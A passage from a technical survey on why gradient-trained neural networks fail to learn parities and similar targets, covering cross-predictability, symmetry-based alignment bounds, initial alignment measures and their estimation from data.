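where F and F′ are two independent draws. It is 1 if the distribution always gives the same function. If it is uniform over M orthogonal functions with values ±1, two draws are the same with probability 1/M and otherwise have correlation zero, so CP = 1/M.

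For random parities of size k on d inputs, the cross-predictability is 1/C(d, k). With 30 inputs, it is 1/4,060 for k = 3 and about 1/155,000,000 for k = 15. It falls polynomially as d grows if k is constant, but faster than any inverse polynomial if k grows with d. Abbe and Sandon prove that noisy gradient descent with full gradients and polynomial resources can learn a random parity of size k exactly when k stays constant. Their proof that it succeeds for constant k allows the network to be designed for the task.

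Cross-predictability is an average over the family, so it can be high even when the family contains many orthogonal functions. One published example combines the 2^d parities with about 2^(d²) functions that copy x₁ except on d inputs. The parities are mutually orthogonal, so no statistical-query learner can learn the whole family. But a random member is almost certainly a near-copy of x₁, so the cross-predictability is close to 1 and guessing x₁ nearly always works.

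Cross-predictability limits gradients much as the size of an orthogonal family does. For any function φ,

E_F[⟨F, φ⟩²] = E_{x,x′}[φ(x)φ(x′)C(x, x′)], with C(x, x′) = E_F[F(x)F(x′)].

The average of C(x, x′)² over pairs of inputs equals CP, so by Cauchy–Schwarz the left side is at most E[φ(x)²]·√CP. For an orthogonal family this gives 1/√|H|, which is weaker than the 1/|H| in Theorem 1 because this bound also allows correlated functions.

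### What the noise assumption does

A learner with the exact gradient could still succeed if its steps were large enough to exploit differences of order 2^(−d/2). Abbe and Sandon point out that even with moderate step sizes, a designer could start parts of the network at local maxima of the loss, where training would amplify a minute early difference. Shamir similarly notes that rescaling each gradient to a standard length gets around a flat loss surface in principle. Here, however, the scaling factor would be enormous and would magnify any error in the gradient.

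Adding Gaussian noise to the gradients blocks these routes. Suppose two runs have the same weights, but one uses labels from the target and the other uses coin-flip labels, and their gradients are a distance Δ apart. If each run adds noise with standard deviation τ to its gradient, the probability of any outcome of the next step differs between the runs by at most Δ/(2τ), whatever the step size. Over T steps, the total difference is at most the sum of Δ/(2τ) over the steps, with Δ measured at the weights of the coin-flip run. Those weights do not depend on the target, so Theorem 1 applies at every step, and for a random parity the average Δ is at most G/2^(d/2). With 100 inputs, G = 20 throughout and τ = 0.001, a million steps improve the chance of a correct guess by less than 0.00001.

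The theorem that Abbe and Sandon prove for general families has the same structure. If J is the total length of the gradient steps that training would take on coin-flip labels, and noise of standard deviation τ follows each step, the trained network's chance of being right on a new input is at most

½ + (J/τ)·CP^(1/4).

A sharper version holds for parities and needs very little noise. For large d, training fails if the number of steps, the step size and the limit on gradient entries are all below 2^(d/10) and the noise variance is at least 2^(−d/10). With 400 inputs, the minimum standard deviation would be about one millionth. Label noise that small would not affect Gaussian elimination, which could round it away.

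The bound is much less informative for small batches. If each step uses m fresh examples, CP in the bound becomes 1/m + (1 − 1/m)CP. With batches of 10,000, the last factor in the bound is about 0.1 however large the family is, so the bound rules out perfect accuracy only if J is less than five times τ. With one example per step, the factor is 1 and the bound is of little use. This reflects a real difference between full-gradient and single-example training. A full gradient averages over all inputs, whose contributions almost cancel when the target is a parity. A gradient from one example still depends on that example's exact label, and about d labelled examples are enough to determine the parity. Abbe and Sandon prove that single-example training of a specially built network learns parities, even with a small amount of noise.

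How precise the gradients must be depends on the batch size. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) shows that if bρ is below 1/8, where b is the batch size and ρ is the maximum error per gradient entry, training on a suitably constructed network can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples, even when the batch is the whole training set. Each example contributes 1/b of the average gradient, and an error below 1/(8b) is too small to hide that contribution. For a batch of 1,000, the error must be below 0.000125.

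### One known target is a family of one

A family bound applies to the average over a family, whose members can differ enormously. In the Gaussian network with 30 inputs, the squared correlations between a target and the derivatives add up to about 2.75 for f(x) = x₁ and about 10⁻⁹ for the full parity, although both belong to the family of all parities. The constant function and the 30 single inputs account for about four fifths of the total over all 2³⁰ members. We can conclude from a family bound that some members are hard, and often that most are, but not which ones.

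If the family contains only one function, |H| = 1 and Theorem 1 gives no useful bound. No bound of this kind that covers all algorithms could do better because, as Shamir notes, an algorithm with the target built in can return it without using any data or, in the statistical-query model, making any queries. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues likewise attribute the difficulty to the random choice of subset, and point out that a suitable recurrent network, which reads its inputs one at a time, can learn the full parity. A proof that an ordinary network fails on one specified function has to use a property of the network, such as the symmetry of its random starting weights, which can make one fixed target as hard as a whole family.

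## How does a symmetric initialisation make a single target hard?

If a network starts from independent random weights, the order of its inputs does not affect how well it trains. A network that can learn the parity of inputs 1 to 50 can therefore learn the parity of any other 50 inputs equally well. Since a network that can learn one of these targets can learn the whole family, the bounds for families of uncorrelated targets also apply to that one target.

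### From the weights to the symmetry

In a fully connected network, the input x affects the output only through the dot products w_j·x, where w_j is the weight vector of first-layer neuron j. Suppose one run trains on examples (x, y) and a second trains on (Mx, y), where M is a fixed transformation that preserves dot products, such as a reordering of the inputs, a change of sign in some of them, or a rotation. Suppose also that the second run starts with first-layer weights Mw_j and the same biases and later layers as the first. Since Mw_j·Mx = w_j·x, every neuron has the same value in the second network at Mx as in the first at x, so the outputs and losses are also equal.

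A gradient step preserves this match. The gradient for w_j is an average of x times a number that depends only on the label and on values inside the network. Those numbers are the same in both runs, but the second run has Mx in place of x, so its gradient is M times the first run's gradient. After the step, the second run's weights are still M times the first run's, and by induction the same holds after any number of steps. Abbe and Boix-Adserà show that the match also survives clipping and noise. M leaves the length of a vector unchanged, so clipping has the same effect in both runs, and Gaussian noise has the same distribution after M acts on it. The argument does not depend on the network's depth, width or activation.

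For random starting weights, the argument requires Mw_j to be as likely as w_j. If the entries are independent draws from one distribution, this holds for every reordering of the inputs. If that distribution is also symmetric about zero, it holds for sign flips, and if it is a Gaussian centred at zero, it holds for rotations too. Rademacher weights have the first two symmetries but not the third, because rotating a vector of +1s and −1s usually produces entries other than ±1.

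Training with such a symmetry is called equivariant under the corresponding group of transformations. The trained network need not be symmetric. For example, a network that has learned f(x) = x₁ depends only on input 1, but the same procedure would have been just as likely to learn x₂ if the labels had copied input 2.

The symmetries that training preserves also depend on the optimiser. According to *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020), gradient descent with momentum preserves rotations, reorderings and sign flips. Adam and AdaGrad, which scale each weight's step based on the size of that weight's past gradients, preserve reorderings and sign flips but not rotations. Changing the network can also remove symmetries. For example, *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) points out that training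 is no longer equivariant under rotations if each weight vector is the entry-by-entry product of two trainable vectors.

### The orbit of a target

The orbit of f is the set of functions f(g(x)) for g in the group. If every g also leaves the input distribution unchanged, equivariant training has the same chance of success on f(g(x)) as on f(x), so its chance of success on f equals its average chance over the orbit. Any combination of coordinate reorderings and sign flips leaves the uniform distribution on the cube unchanged. Under the group of these operations, the orbit of a parity of k inputs consists of all C(d, k) parities of that size and their negatives.

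Li and colleagues credit this insight to a 2004 paper by Andrew Ng and illustrate it with a small task. Each input vector has a single nonzero entry, which is +1 or −1 and equals the label, so adding up the entries always gives the right answer. But a rotation-equivariant procedure can use only the dot products between input vectors. After fewer than d/2 examples, a new input has at least an even chance of being perpendicular to all the earlier ones. When it is perpendicular, the prediction cannot depend on the label, so the procedure is wrong at least a quarter of the time overall.

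In that task, training needs more examples because of the symmetry. Abbe and Boix-Adserà use the same symmetry to bound the number of training steps.

### G-alignment

Their measure of how spread out an orbit is, the G-alignment, is

A = max over h of E_g[⟨f∘g, h⟩²],

where f∘g is the function f(g(x)), g is a uniformly random element of the group G, and h is any function with an average square of 1. If A is small, no single function correlates noticeably with more than a small part of the orbit. This applies in particular to the derivatives φ_k of the network's output, after rescaling.

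Theorem 3.1 of Abbe and Boix-Adserà turns this into a limit on training. Training runs for T steps, and the noise, of standard deviation τ, enters after the multiplication by the step size η. Let R be the clipping radius, the maximum length of the vector of derivatives φ_k(x) at any input. If training is equivariant under G and G preserves the input distribution, then

P(E[(N(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[f(x)²] − ε) ≤ (ηR/2τ)·√(T·A) + A/ε.

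The left side is the probability that the trained network beats the constant output zero by at least ε.

The proof again compares two runs, one trained on a random member of the orbit and one on uninformative labels, which here are all zero. The first term on the right bounds how far the two runs can diverge. At each step, the average squared distance between their updates is at most η²R²A. The proof sums these squared distances and takes the square root only at the end, so the bound grows like √T rather than T. The second term bounds the probability that the all-zero run produces a good network by chance. That run never used the target, so the average squared correlation between its output N and a random member of the orbit is at most A·E[N(x)²]. To beat the zero function by ε, N must have a squared correlation with the target of at least ε·E[N(x)²], which by Markov's inequality has probability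 at most A/ε.

The theorem also allows baselines other than zero, provided the group leaves them unchanged. Abbe and Boix-Adserà need this for staircase functions, which training can learn in stages.

### Calculating the alignment on the cube

For reorderings and sign flips, the alignment has a simple formula. Let g first reorder the inputs and then multiply them by a random vector s of signs. Each term f̂(S)χ_S in the Fourier expansion of f becomes f̂(S)χ_S(s) times the parity on some reordered set S′ of the same size. The correlation with h is therefore

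⟨f∘g, h⟩ = Σ_S f̂(S) χ_S(s) ĥ(S′).

Squaring this gives a product for every pair of sets. Averaging over s removes all products of two different sets, because different parities are orthogonal. What remains is the sum of f̂(S)²ĥ(S′)². Under a random reordering, S′ is equally likely to be any set of the same size, so the average of ĥ(S′)² is the total squared weight of h at degree |S|, divided by C(d, |S|). The squared weights of h add up to 1, and the best h puts all of its weight at a single degree. Hence Lemma 3.5 of Abbe and Boix-Adserà:

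A = max over k of (1/C(d, k)) Σ f̂(S)², where the sum runs over all S of size k.

Since there are C(d, k) sets of size k, A is the largest average squared Fourier coefficient at any one degree. A single parity of size k has one coefficient equal to 1 and all others equal to 0, so A = 1/C(d, k).

The parity of 50 out of 100 inputs is one of about 10²⁹ parities of that size, so the alignment is about 10⁻²⁹. If ηR/τ = 100, the theorem's leading term is 50·√(T·10⁻²⁹), which reaches ½ only when T is about 10²⁵. After a million steps, the chance of a noticeable improvement is below two in ten billion. The table gives the corresponding step counts for other parities of 100 inputs.

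| Size of the parity | Parities of that size | Steps until the leading term reaches ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or 97 | 161,700 | 16 |
| 5 or 95 | 75 million | 7,500 |
| 10 or 90 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 1.7 × 10⁹ |
| 20 or 80 | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 5.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| 50 | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |

These are lower limits on training time, so the theorem doesn't imply that a network will learn the parity of three inputs in 16 steps, or that it will ever learn the parity of 97.

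The bound based on cross-predictability is much weaker. Replacing A with √CP would lower the last entry from 10²⁵ steps to about 3 × 10¹⁰. One practical advantage of cross-predictability is that we can estimate it by sampling random transformations and inputs, without knowing the Fourier expansion. But a sampled estimate cannot establish a value much smaller than its sampling error.

The same alignment A also limits kernel methods, which fit a weighted sum of fixed features to the data and involve no gradient noise. They include training in the infinite-width limit where the tangent kernel stays constant. *On (not) learning the Möbius function* (Pozdnyakov, 2026) shows that if the group leaves the kernel unchanged and the target's average square is 1, reaching an average squared error below ε takes at least (1 − ε)/A training examples. For the parity of 50 out of 100 inputs, reaching an error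 below ½ takes at least about 5 × 10²⁸ examples.

### Targets that only sign flips make hard

For parities, reordering the inputs is enough to show that a single target is hard. Some other targets stay the same under every reordering, so the argument for them needs the sign flips. Abbe and Boix-Adserà give an example that depends only on the number of inputs equal to +1. The target is 0 if this number is even, +1 if it leaves remainder 1 after division by 4, and −1 if it leaves remainder 3. Reordering the inputs does not change this target, so earlier arguments that used only reorderings could not show that it is hard.

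The target is the imaginary part of a product with one factor for each of the d inputs. The factor is the imaginary unit i if the input is +1 and 1 if it is −1, which equals ((1 + i)/2)(1 + i·x_j). Multiplying out the product gives 2^d terms, one for each parity, and every coefficient has absolute value 2^(−d/2). No squared Fourier coefficient of the target therefore exceeds 2^−d, and because the initialisation is symmetric under sign flips, the alignment has the same upper bound. With 30 inputs, that is about one billionth. The target depends only on the sum of the inputs, so a network with about d ReLU neurons can represent it exactly.

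Pozdnyakov applies the argument to the Möbius function μ(n), which was not designed to be hard to learn. It is 0 if a square larger than 1 divides n. Otherwise it is +1 or −1, depending on whether n has an even or odd number of prime factors. If the inputs are the d binary digits of n, the alignment under sign flips is the largest squared Fourier coefficient of μ. A theorem from number theory implies that no coefficient exceeds 2^(−d^(1/10)) for large enough d. This bound is smaller than every inverse polynomial in d, so a fully connected network with Gaussian weights cannot weakly learn μ by noisy gradient descent with polynomial resources.

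The result is purely asymptotic, however. At d = 100 the expression equals one third, and it falls below 0.001 only at nearly ten billion digits. Pozdnyakov proves a similar theorem for inputs that encode the remainders of n modulo many primes. He cites experiments by Lowry-Duda in which transformers, the architecture behind current language models, did better than chance at using such remainders to predict whether μ(n) is zero, but struggled to beat guessing on μ(n) itself. The theorem does not cover transformers that learn how to encode their inputs, although Pozdnyakov expects them to fail too.

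### What fully connected networks can weakly learn

The formula for A shows which targets on the cube escape the bound. If the average of f² is at most 1, then at any degree k with both k and d − k larger than a constant c, the average squared coefficient is at most 1/C(d, c + 1), which falls like d^−(c+1). The alignment can therefore stay above a fixed inverse power of d only if the target has a non-negligible coefficient at a degree very close to 0 or d.

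Abbe and Boix-Adserà prove that this condition is also sufficient. Noisy gradient descent on fully connected networks with independent, symmetric initial weights can efficiently weakly learn a sequence of targets, one for each d, if and only if, for some constant c, each target has a Fourier coefficient of size at least of order d^(−c) on a set of at most c or at least d − c inputs.

The proof of the positive half uses a two-layer network that learns in a single step. Each first-layer weight is 0 with probability 1 − p, and otherwise +1 or −1 with equal chance. The activation is 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 and 0 elsewhere. If a neuron has nonzero weights on exactly the coordinates in S, it is active only when its weighted coordinates, each ±1, sum to 0 or 1. This fixes how many of them are −1, so the parity χ_S has the same value on every input where the neuron is active. The neuron's correlation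 with χ_S therefore equals, up to sign, the fraction of inputs on which it is active. This fraction shrinks only like 1/√|S|, and is 0.08 for |S| = 100. Choosing p = k/d makes sets of size k reasonably likely.

This construction is far from practical. The value of p depends on the degree of the useful coefficient, so the designer must know something about the target. The proof also needs a width that is polynomial in d but enormous, at 10²⁶ neurons even for the target f(x) = x₁ with 100 inputs. For an ordinary network with a given activation and weight distribution, the condition on the coefficients is necessary but may not be sufficient. Gaussian weights, for example, can fail when the useful coefficient has high degree.

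A similar characterisation holds for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, with Gaussian weights and the group of rotations. Spherical harmonics take the place of parities. They are polynomials on the sphere, sorted by degree so that functions of different degrees are orthogonal, and a rotation turns a harmonic of degree l into another of the same degree. A random rotation favours no direction within the space of degree-l harmonics. The average squared correlation between a rotated harmonic and a fixed one is therefore 1 divided by the dimension of that space, if both have an average square of 1. The alignment is

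A = max over l of (squared weight of f at degree l)/(dimension at degree l).

With 100 inputs, the harmonics of degrees 1, 2 and 3 span spaces of dimension 100, 5,049 and 171,600, and those of degree 10 span about 4 × 10¹³ dimensions. Unlike the binomial coefficients on the cube, these dimensions keep growing with degree, so the sphere has no second range of learnable targets at high degree. Fully connected networks with Gaussian weights can weakly learn a sequence of targets on the sphere if and only if, for some constant c, the harmonics of degree at most c account for at least a fraction d^(−c) of the target's squared weight.

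*Learning single-index models via harmonic decomposition* (2025) studies targets that depend on a single hidden direction. For each harmonic degree, it gives one lower bound on the number of examples and another on the running time. The degree that needs the fewest examples may differ from the one that needs the least running time.

In both characterisations of weak learning, the negative result applies to fully connected networks of any depth, while the positive result needs only two layers. So if a deep fully connected network can weakly learn a sequence of targets efficiently, some two-layer network can too. Depth may still reduce the number of neurons or steps, or help a network go from a slight advantage over guessing to high accuracy.

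### Stochastic gradient descent and the sum modulo 8

The bounds on gradient training so far in this section all concern noisy population gradients, but ordinary stochastic gradient descent updates the weights after each example or small batch. Zhao points out that a bound based on correlations applies to a particular algorithm only if one also proves that correlation queries could reproduce the algorithm's steps. Individual examples carry enough information to identify a parity, so no argument based on missing information can rule out that stochastic gradient descent succeeds.

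Abbe and Boix-Adserà therefore rely on a cryptographic assumption about learning parity with noise. In this problem, each label is the parity of an unknown set of inputs, but some labels are wrong. Their version adds Gaussian noise to each label and fixes the size of the set at half the inputs, rounded down. They assume that no polynomial-size computation can use these noisy labels to predict the parity of a new input vector with probability 0.9.

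If stochastic gradient descent could learn the parity of the first half of the inputs from noisy labels in polynomial time, it could learn the parity of any unknown half just as well, because training is equivariant and the order of the inputs makes no difference. That would solve the cryptographic problem in polynomial time, which the assumption rules out.

Their main example is the sum x₁ + … + x_d modulo 8, which no reordering changes. With symmetric weights, a procedure that learns this sum must also learn

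s₁x₁ + … + s_dx_d modulo 8

for any unknown signs s_i. This second task contains a hidden parity. Let s_i be +1 for the inputs in S and −1 for all others, and let n be the number of inputs in S that equal −1. The inputs in S add up to |S| − 2n, and the signed sum is twice that amount minus the sum of all inputs:

s₁x₁ + … + s_dx_d = 2|S| − 4n − (x₁ + … + x_d).

Modulo 8, the term 4n is 0 if n is even and 4 if n is odd, so it depends only on the parity of S. Everything else on the right is known. Anyone with noisy examples of the parity can therefore convert them into noisy examples of the signed sum, train the network on them, and recover the parity of a new input from the network's prediction. The conversion doubles the noise, because the two possible values of the signed sum are 4 apart and the two parity labels are 2 apart.

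It follows that stochastic gradient descent on a fully connected network with independent, symmetric initial weights cannot learn the sum modulo 8 from noisy labels to an average squared error of at most 0.0001 in polynomial time. The result holds for any depth, and also for mini-batches, Adam and AdaGrad, which preserve the sign-flip symmetry. It depends on the symmetric weights, because a designer could otherwise choose starting weights that already compute the sum modulo 8. The labels must also be noisy, since Gaussian elimination solves the parity problem when they are exact.

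The assumption is standard. Abbe and Boix-Adserà derive their version from the usual problem, in which a share of the labels is flipped at random, provided that this problem stays hard when the share falls slowly towards zero as d grows. According to *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026), researchers widely conjecture that the problem is hard even when the share is only about 1/√d, which falls faster than the proof requires. The best known algorithms for that case are still far from polynomial time.

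### Where the symmetry argument stops

The theorem for noisy gradient descent requires the group to leave the input distribution unchanged, and real data rarely satisfy this. If someone shuffles the pixels of every photograph in a collection in the same way, a fully connected network learns the labels as well as before, but the shuffled images no longer look like photographs, so the input distribution has changed. Each version of the target in the orbit then has a different input distribution, whereas the theorem applies to many targets on the same one. Abbe and Boix-Adserà leave open whether a similar bound holds for data that are only approximately symmetric.

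The argument also fails for the full parity. Reordering the inputs does not change their product, and sign flips can only multiply it by −1. The formula gives an alignment of 1/C(d, d) = 1, so the theorem's bound is at least 1 and rules out nothing. Gaussian weights are also symmetric under rotations, but the only rotations that map the cube onto itself are combinations of reorderings and sign flips. In 2022, Abbe and Boix-Adserà wrote that proving failure on the full parity with Gaussian weights would be a significant advance, because no obvious symmetry implies it. Two years later, Abbe and colleagues proved a negative result for this target using the gradient alignment at initialisation rather than symmetry.

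## Can alignment measured before training predict failure?

Applying the symmetry argument requires the target's Fourier coefficients, or at least its labels on transformed inputs. Someone with labelled examples usually has neither, but can easily calculate how strongly the labels correlate with an untrained network. For fully connected networks, a theorem links a negligible correlation to failure. The measured correlation is a much weaker practical test, mainly because correlations that small are hard to distinguish from sampling error.

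### The initial alignment

In 2020, Abbe and Sandon conjectured that if the average squared correlation between a target and the output of a random network is negligible, gradient descent will fail on that target in any polynomial number of steps, even without added noise. Two years later, Abbe and colleagues proved a version of this. Their measure is the initial alignment, or INAL:

INAL(f) = max over neurons v of E_θ[⟨f, N_v⟩²],

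where N_v(x) is the value of neuron v at input x and the average runs over the random initial weights θ. The maximum is outside the average, so one lucky draw of the weights does not count. For a single neuron with activation σ, whose weights and bias are independent Gaussians of variance 1/d, the measure becomes

INAL(f, σ) = E_{w,b}[⟨f, σ(w·x + b)⟩²].

The theorem applies to targets with values ±1 and inputs drawn uniformly from the cube. If INAL(f, σ) is negligible for an "expressive" activation such as the ReLU, then noisy gradient descent with polynomial resources cannot weakly learn a padded version of the target on any fully connected network with independent, identically distributed initial weights. The padded version adds irrelevant inputs until there are d^(1+ε) in total, for any fixed ε > 0.

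The condition involves only one Gaussian neuron, but the conclusion covers every depth, activation and weight distribution. The theorem is weaker than the conjecture because it requires noise in the gradients and the extra inputs.

There is also a quantitative version. If the INAL is of order d^(−c), the trained network's correlation with the padded target is at most of order

d^(−ε(c−1)/(4(1+ε)))

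times a factor that depends on the number of steps, the step size, the number of weights, the clipping limit and the noise. This is a weak guarantee. If padding takes the number of inputs from d to d², the exponent is −(c − 1)/8, so an INAL of d^(−9) contributes only a factor of 1/d.

### From a small INAL to a hard target

The proof first splits the INAL by Fourier coefficient:

INAL(f, σ) = Σ_S f̂(S)² INAL(χ_S, σ).

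As with the G-alignment, the products of different coefficients average to zero, here because each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative. The INAL for the majority of three bits is therefore three quarters of the value for a single input plus one quarter of the value for a 3-parity.

The next step shows that parities of constant size have a noticeable INAL. Let S contain k inputs. The other d − k inputs add a random amount to the neuron's weighted sum, and this amount is close to a Gaussian Y with variance 1. Averaging over it replaces the activation with a smoothed version, g(t) = E[σ(t + Y)], which has derivatives of every order even if σ has a kink. The proof expands g in powers of the remaining part, which is the sum of w_i x_i over S plus the bias. As in the calculation for threshold functions, powers below k have no correlation with χ_S. The k-th power contributes the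 k-th derivative of g at zero, multiplied by the k weights. Each weight has a mean square of 1/d, so for large d

INAL(χ_S, σ) ≈ g⁽ᵏ⁾(0)²/d^k.

If the k-th derivative is zero, the next power brings in the bias as an extra factor and contributes a term of order d^(−(k+1)).

An activation is expressive if it grows no faster than a polynomial and no two consecutive derivatives of g vanish at zero. The ReLU and the sign function are both expressive. For the ReLU, the only derivatives of g that vanish at zero are the odd ones from the third onwards. With any expressive activation, a parity of k inputs has an INAL of at least order d^(−(k+1)).

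No term in the Fourier sum is negative, so the target's total squared weight at degree k is at most INAL(f, σ) divided by the INAL of a k-parity. If INAL(f, σ) is negligible, the target has negligible weight at every fixed degree. For a ReLU neuron with 100 inputs and a target whose INAL is 10⁻¹⁵, the target's weight is at most 6 × 10⁻¹¹ at degree 2 and 6 × 10⁻⁷ at degree 4. At degree 10 the bound is above 1, so it doesn't restrict the weight.

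The last step uses the padding, which increases the number of inputs from d to N = d^(1+ε). A random reordering sends a set of k relevant inputs to a random set of k among all N. The reordered term can correlate with the original target only if this new set lies entirely among the d relevant inputs, which happens with probability at most (d/N)^k = d^(−εk). The cross-predictability of the orbit is therefore at most d^(−εk) plus the target's weight below degree k. Since this holds for every k, the cross-predictability is negligible, and the bound for families of uncorrelated targets completes the proof.

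### Why the theorem needs padding and excludes polynomials

A high-degree target can have a very small orbit. The full parity on 100 inputs, for example, is the only parity that uses all 100, so its orbit has one member. After padding to 10,000 inputs, it is one of more than 10²⁴¹ parities that use exactly 100 inputs.

The padding is necessary for any result that covers every weight distribution. The full parity has an exponentially small INAL for Gaussian ReLU neurons, yet some networks with Rademacher weights learn it. Abbe and colleagues mention one such network, with a cosine activation, for which the same parity becomes hard when the number of inputs is doubled. They knew of no similar example with Gaussian weights and conjectured that, with those weights, the full parity is hard even without padding. The 2024 result on high-degree parities confirms this for two-layer ReLU networks trained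 on the correlation loss.

The theorem would be false if it allowed polynomial activations. If σ(t) = t², a neuron's output contains only products of at most two inputs, so its correlation with a 3-parity is zero. The theorem would imply that no fully connected network can learn a padded 3-parity, but ReLU networks learn parities of constant size in polynomial time. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that polynomials are the only exception among activations of at most polynomial growth.

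### The experiments

To test the idea in practice, Abbe and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on three targets with 100 inputs: the majority of all inputs, a 3-parity, and the 9-step staircase

sgn(x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₉).

Training used stochastic gradient descent with batches of 1,000 for 100 epochs (passes through the training data). The network did not reach good accuracy on the 3-parity or the staircase. Both functions had an estimated INAL about one twentieth that of the majority function.

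Neither failure is an instance of the theorem, because both targets have a noticeable INAL. The INAL of a 3-parity falls only like d^(−4), and standard networks can learn the target in polynomial time. The network failed here because learning was too slow for this training budget. The staircase is a majority vote among nine products, including x₁, that behave like independent coin flips. A network that learned only x₁ would therefore agree with the staircase on 64% of inputs, enough to count as a weak learner.

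The estimates are also doubtful. The Fourier formula gives an INAL of about 0.0016 for the majority, roughly a tenth of that for the staircase, and 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ for the 3-parity. The true value for the parity is therefore about a millionth of the majority's, and the reported ratio of one twentieth is almost certainly due to sampling error.

Abbe and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR photographs to separate cats from dogs, birds from deer, and frogs from trucks. They found that a large difference in INAL went with a large difference in accuracy. But with only three tasks, the two rankings would match perfectly by chance one time in six, and the theorem does not cover convolutional networks or image data.

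### How sampling error hides small alignments

Estimating the INAL requires M labelled examples and some randomly initialised networks, but no gradients. For each neuron, one averages the label times the neuron's value over the examples, squares the result, and averages the squares over the networks. Squaring turns random error into an upward bias, so on average the estimate exceeds the true value by about E[σ(w·x + b)²]/M, or 1/(2M) for a ReLU neuron. Drawing more networks does not reduce this bias, because they all use the same examples.

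The table shows how many examples are needed to make the bias as small as the true value, for parities of 100 inputs and a Gaussian ReLU neuron.

| Size of the parity | INAL | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025 | 200 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 32,000 |
| 3 or 4 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 310 million |
| 5 or 6 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹² | 330 billion |

Alignment measured on 50,000 examples doesn't distinguish a 3-parity from the full parity, although the network can learn only the 3-parity in polynomial time. Repeating the calculation with coin-flip labels shows how large the bias in the measurement is, but subtracting this bias still leaves random fluctuations of similar size.

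The gradient alignment, which compares the gradient on the target's labels with the gradient on random labels, has the same problem. Under the squared and correlation losses, it is the kernel alignment that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured, averaged over initial weights. Later work calls this kernel alignment "label-gradient alignment". The derivative of the network's output with respect to an output weight is the hidden neuron that the weight multiplies, so the gradient alignment is at least the sum of the last hidden neurons' average squared correlations with the target. It also includes any signal in the gradients for the earlier weights.

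Estimating the gradient alignment means calculating one gradient per example and averaging them, weighted by the labels. This takes far less computation than the whole kernel matrix, which took Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues up to 32 hours on four graphics processors for ResNet18 and the 60,000 images of CIFAR10. The upward bias is now the average squared length of the output's gradient, divided by the number of examples, M. For a two-layer network with 100 inputs and 300 neurons, that squared length is about 200, while the gradient alignment is about 0.6 for the majority and 10⁻⁶ for a 3-parity. Detecting the parity would therefore take nearly 200 million examples.

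Measuring the alignment can thus require more data than learning the target. According to an analysis that Abbe and colleagues cite in their paper on high-degree parities, learning a parity of k out of d inputs takes about d^(k−1) examples, up to logarithmic factors. For three inputs out of 100, that is on the order of 10,000 examples.

### Ranking tasks and ranking networks

Label-gradient alignment does better at ranking targets for a given network when the values are large enough to measure. Besides the relabelled photographs, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested targets of the form sign(v·x) for different directions v. All of these targets are linear, but convolutional networks were more accurate on those with higher alignment. The alignment did not predict how accurate the networks would be. They did much better than their fixed-kernel versions on these linear targets, but worse on the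 relabelled photographs.

High alignment also doesn't guarantee success. A target with half its squared weight on x₁ and half on the full parity has about half the alignment of x₁. That is still large, but a network may never learn the parity part. The same is true in kernel theory. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues prove that, for a target with an average square of 1, the squared kernel norm is at least 1 divided by the alignment. This norm controls how many examples the standard guarantees require. It must be large when alignment is low, but it can still be large when alignment is high.

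Alignment is less useful for comparing different networks on one task. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues split CIFAR10 into two groups of five classes and measured how much of the label vector's length lay along the 50 leading eigenvectors of each network's kernel.

| Network | Before training | After training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers, fully connected | 26.0% | 63.6% | 67.6% |
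| LeNet, a small convolutional network | 25.8% | 83.0% | 75.0% |
| ResNet18 | 22.7% | 96.7% | 81.4% |

The network with the lowest alignment before training ended with the highest accuracy, because its kernel changed most during training.

Researchers in neural architecture search, which automates the design of networks, have tested similar measures on a larger scale, since a reliable score at initialisation would let them avoid training every candidate. *Demystifying the Neural Tangent Kernel from a Practical Perspective* (Mok, Na and colleagues, 2022) examined three scores based on the initial kernel. Their correlation with final accuracy varied greatly between benchmarks, and was negative for two of the scores on two collections of networks. Changing the distribution of the initial weights also changed the results. Label-gradient alignment ranked networks usefully, but only after a few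 epochs of training.

Newer scores have not resolved whether alignment measured before training predicts failure. *CoRA-NAS* (2026) reports that no single training-free score reliably beats counting a network's parameters or arithmetic operations. The score in *InTrain* (2026) has a rank correlation of 0.75 with final accuracy on a standard benchmark, but it is calculated using randomly generated labels, so it must reflect general properties of the network rather than its alignment with a particular target.

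### Recent tests on image data

Real image labels are much better aligned with untrained networks than parities are. *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (Marreddy and Liu, 2026) measured the squared projection of CIFAR-10 labels onto each kernel eigenvector for two five-layer networks, one fully connected and one convolutional. Apart from the top few eigenvectors, the squared projection was roughly proportional to the square of the eigenvalue, so the labels had very little weight in the directions that are slowest to learn.

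Their explanation is that similar images tend to have similar labels. For two inputs separated by a small angle θ, the kernel's smaller eigenvalue is of order θ and corresponds to the difference between the two outputs. If the labels also differ by at most order θ, their squared projection onto this direction is of order θ². A parity violates this assumption because flipping one relevant input bit always flips the label. Results on ordinary image benchmarks are therefore weak evidence about targets with negligible alignment.

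The most detailed recent test uses artificial targets on real images. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, approximate the kernel's eigenfunctions by products of Hermite polynomials, which are the orthogonal polynomials for Gaussian data. Let γ_i be the variance of the images along their i-th principal direction. A polynomial with degree α_i in each direction i has the predicted eigenvalue

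λ = c · γ₁^(α₁) γ₂^(α₂) ⋯,

where c depends on the kernel and the total degree. On the cube, where all directions have the same variance, only the degree matters. In images, a quadratic function of a high-variance direction can have a larger eigenvalue than a linear function of a low-variance one.

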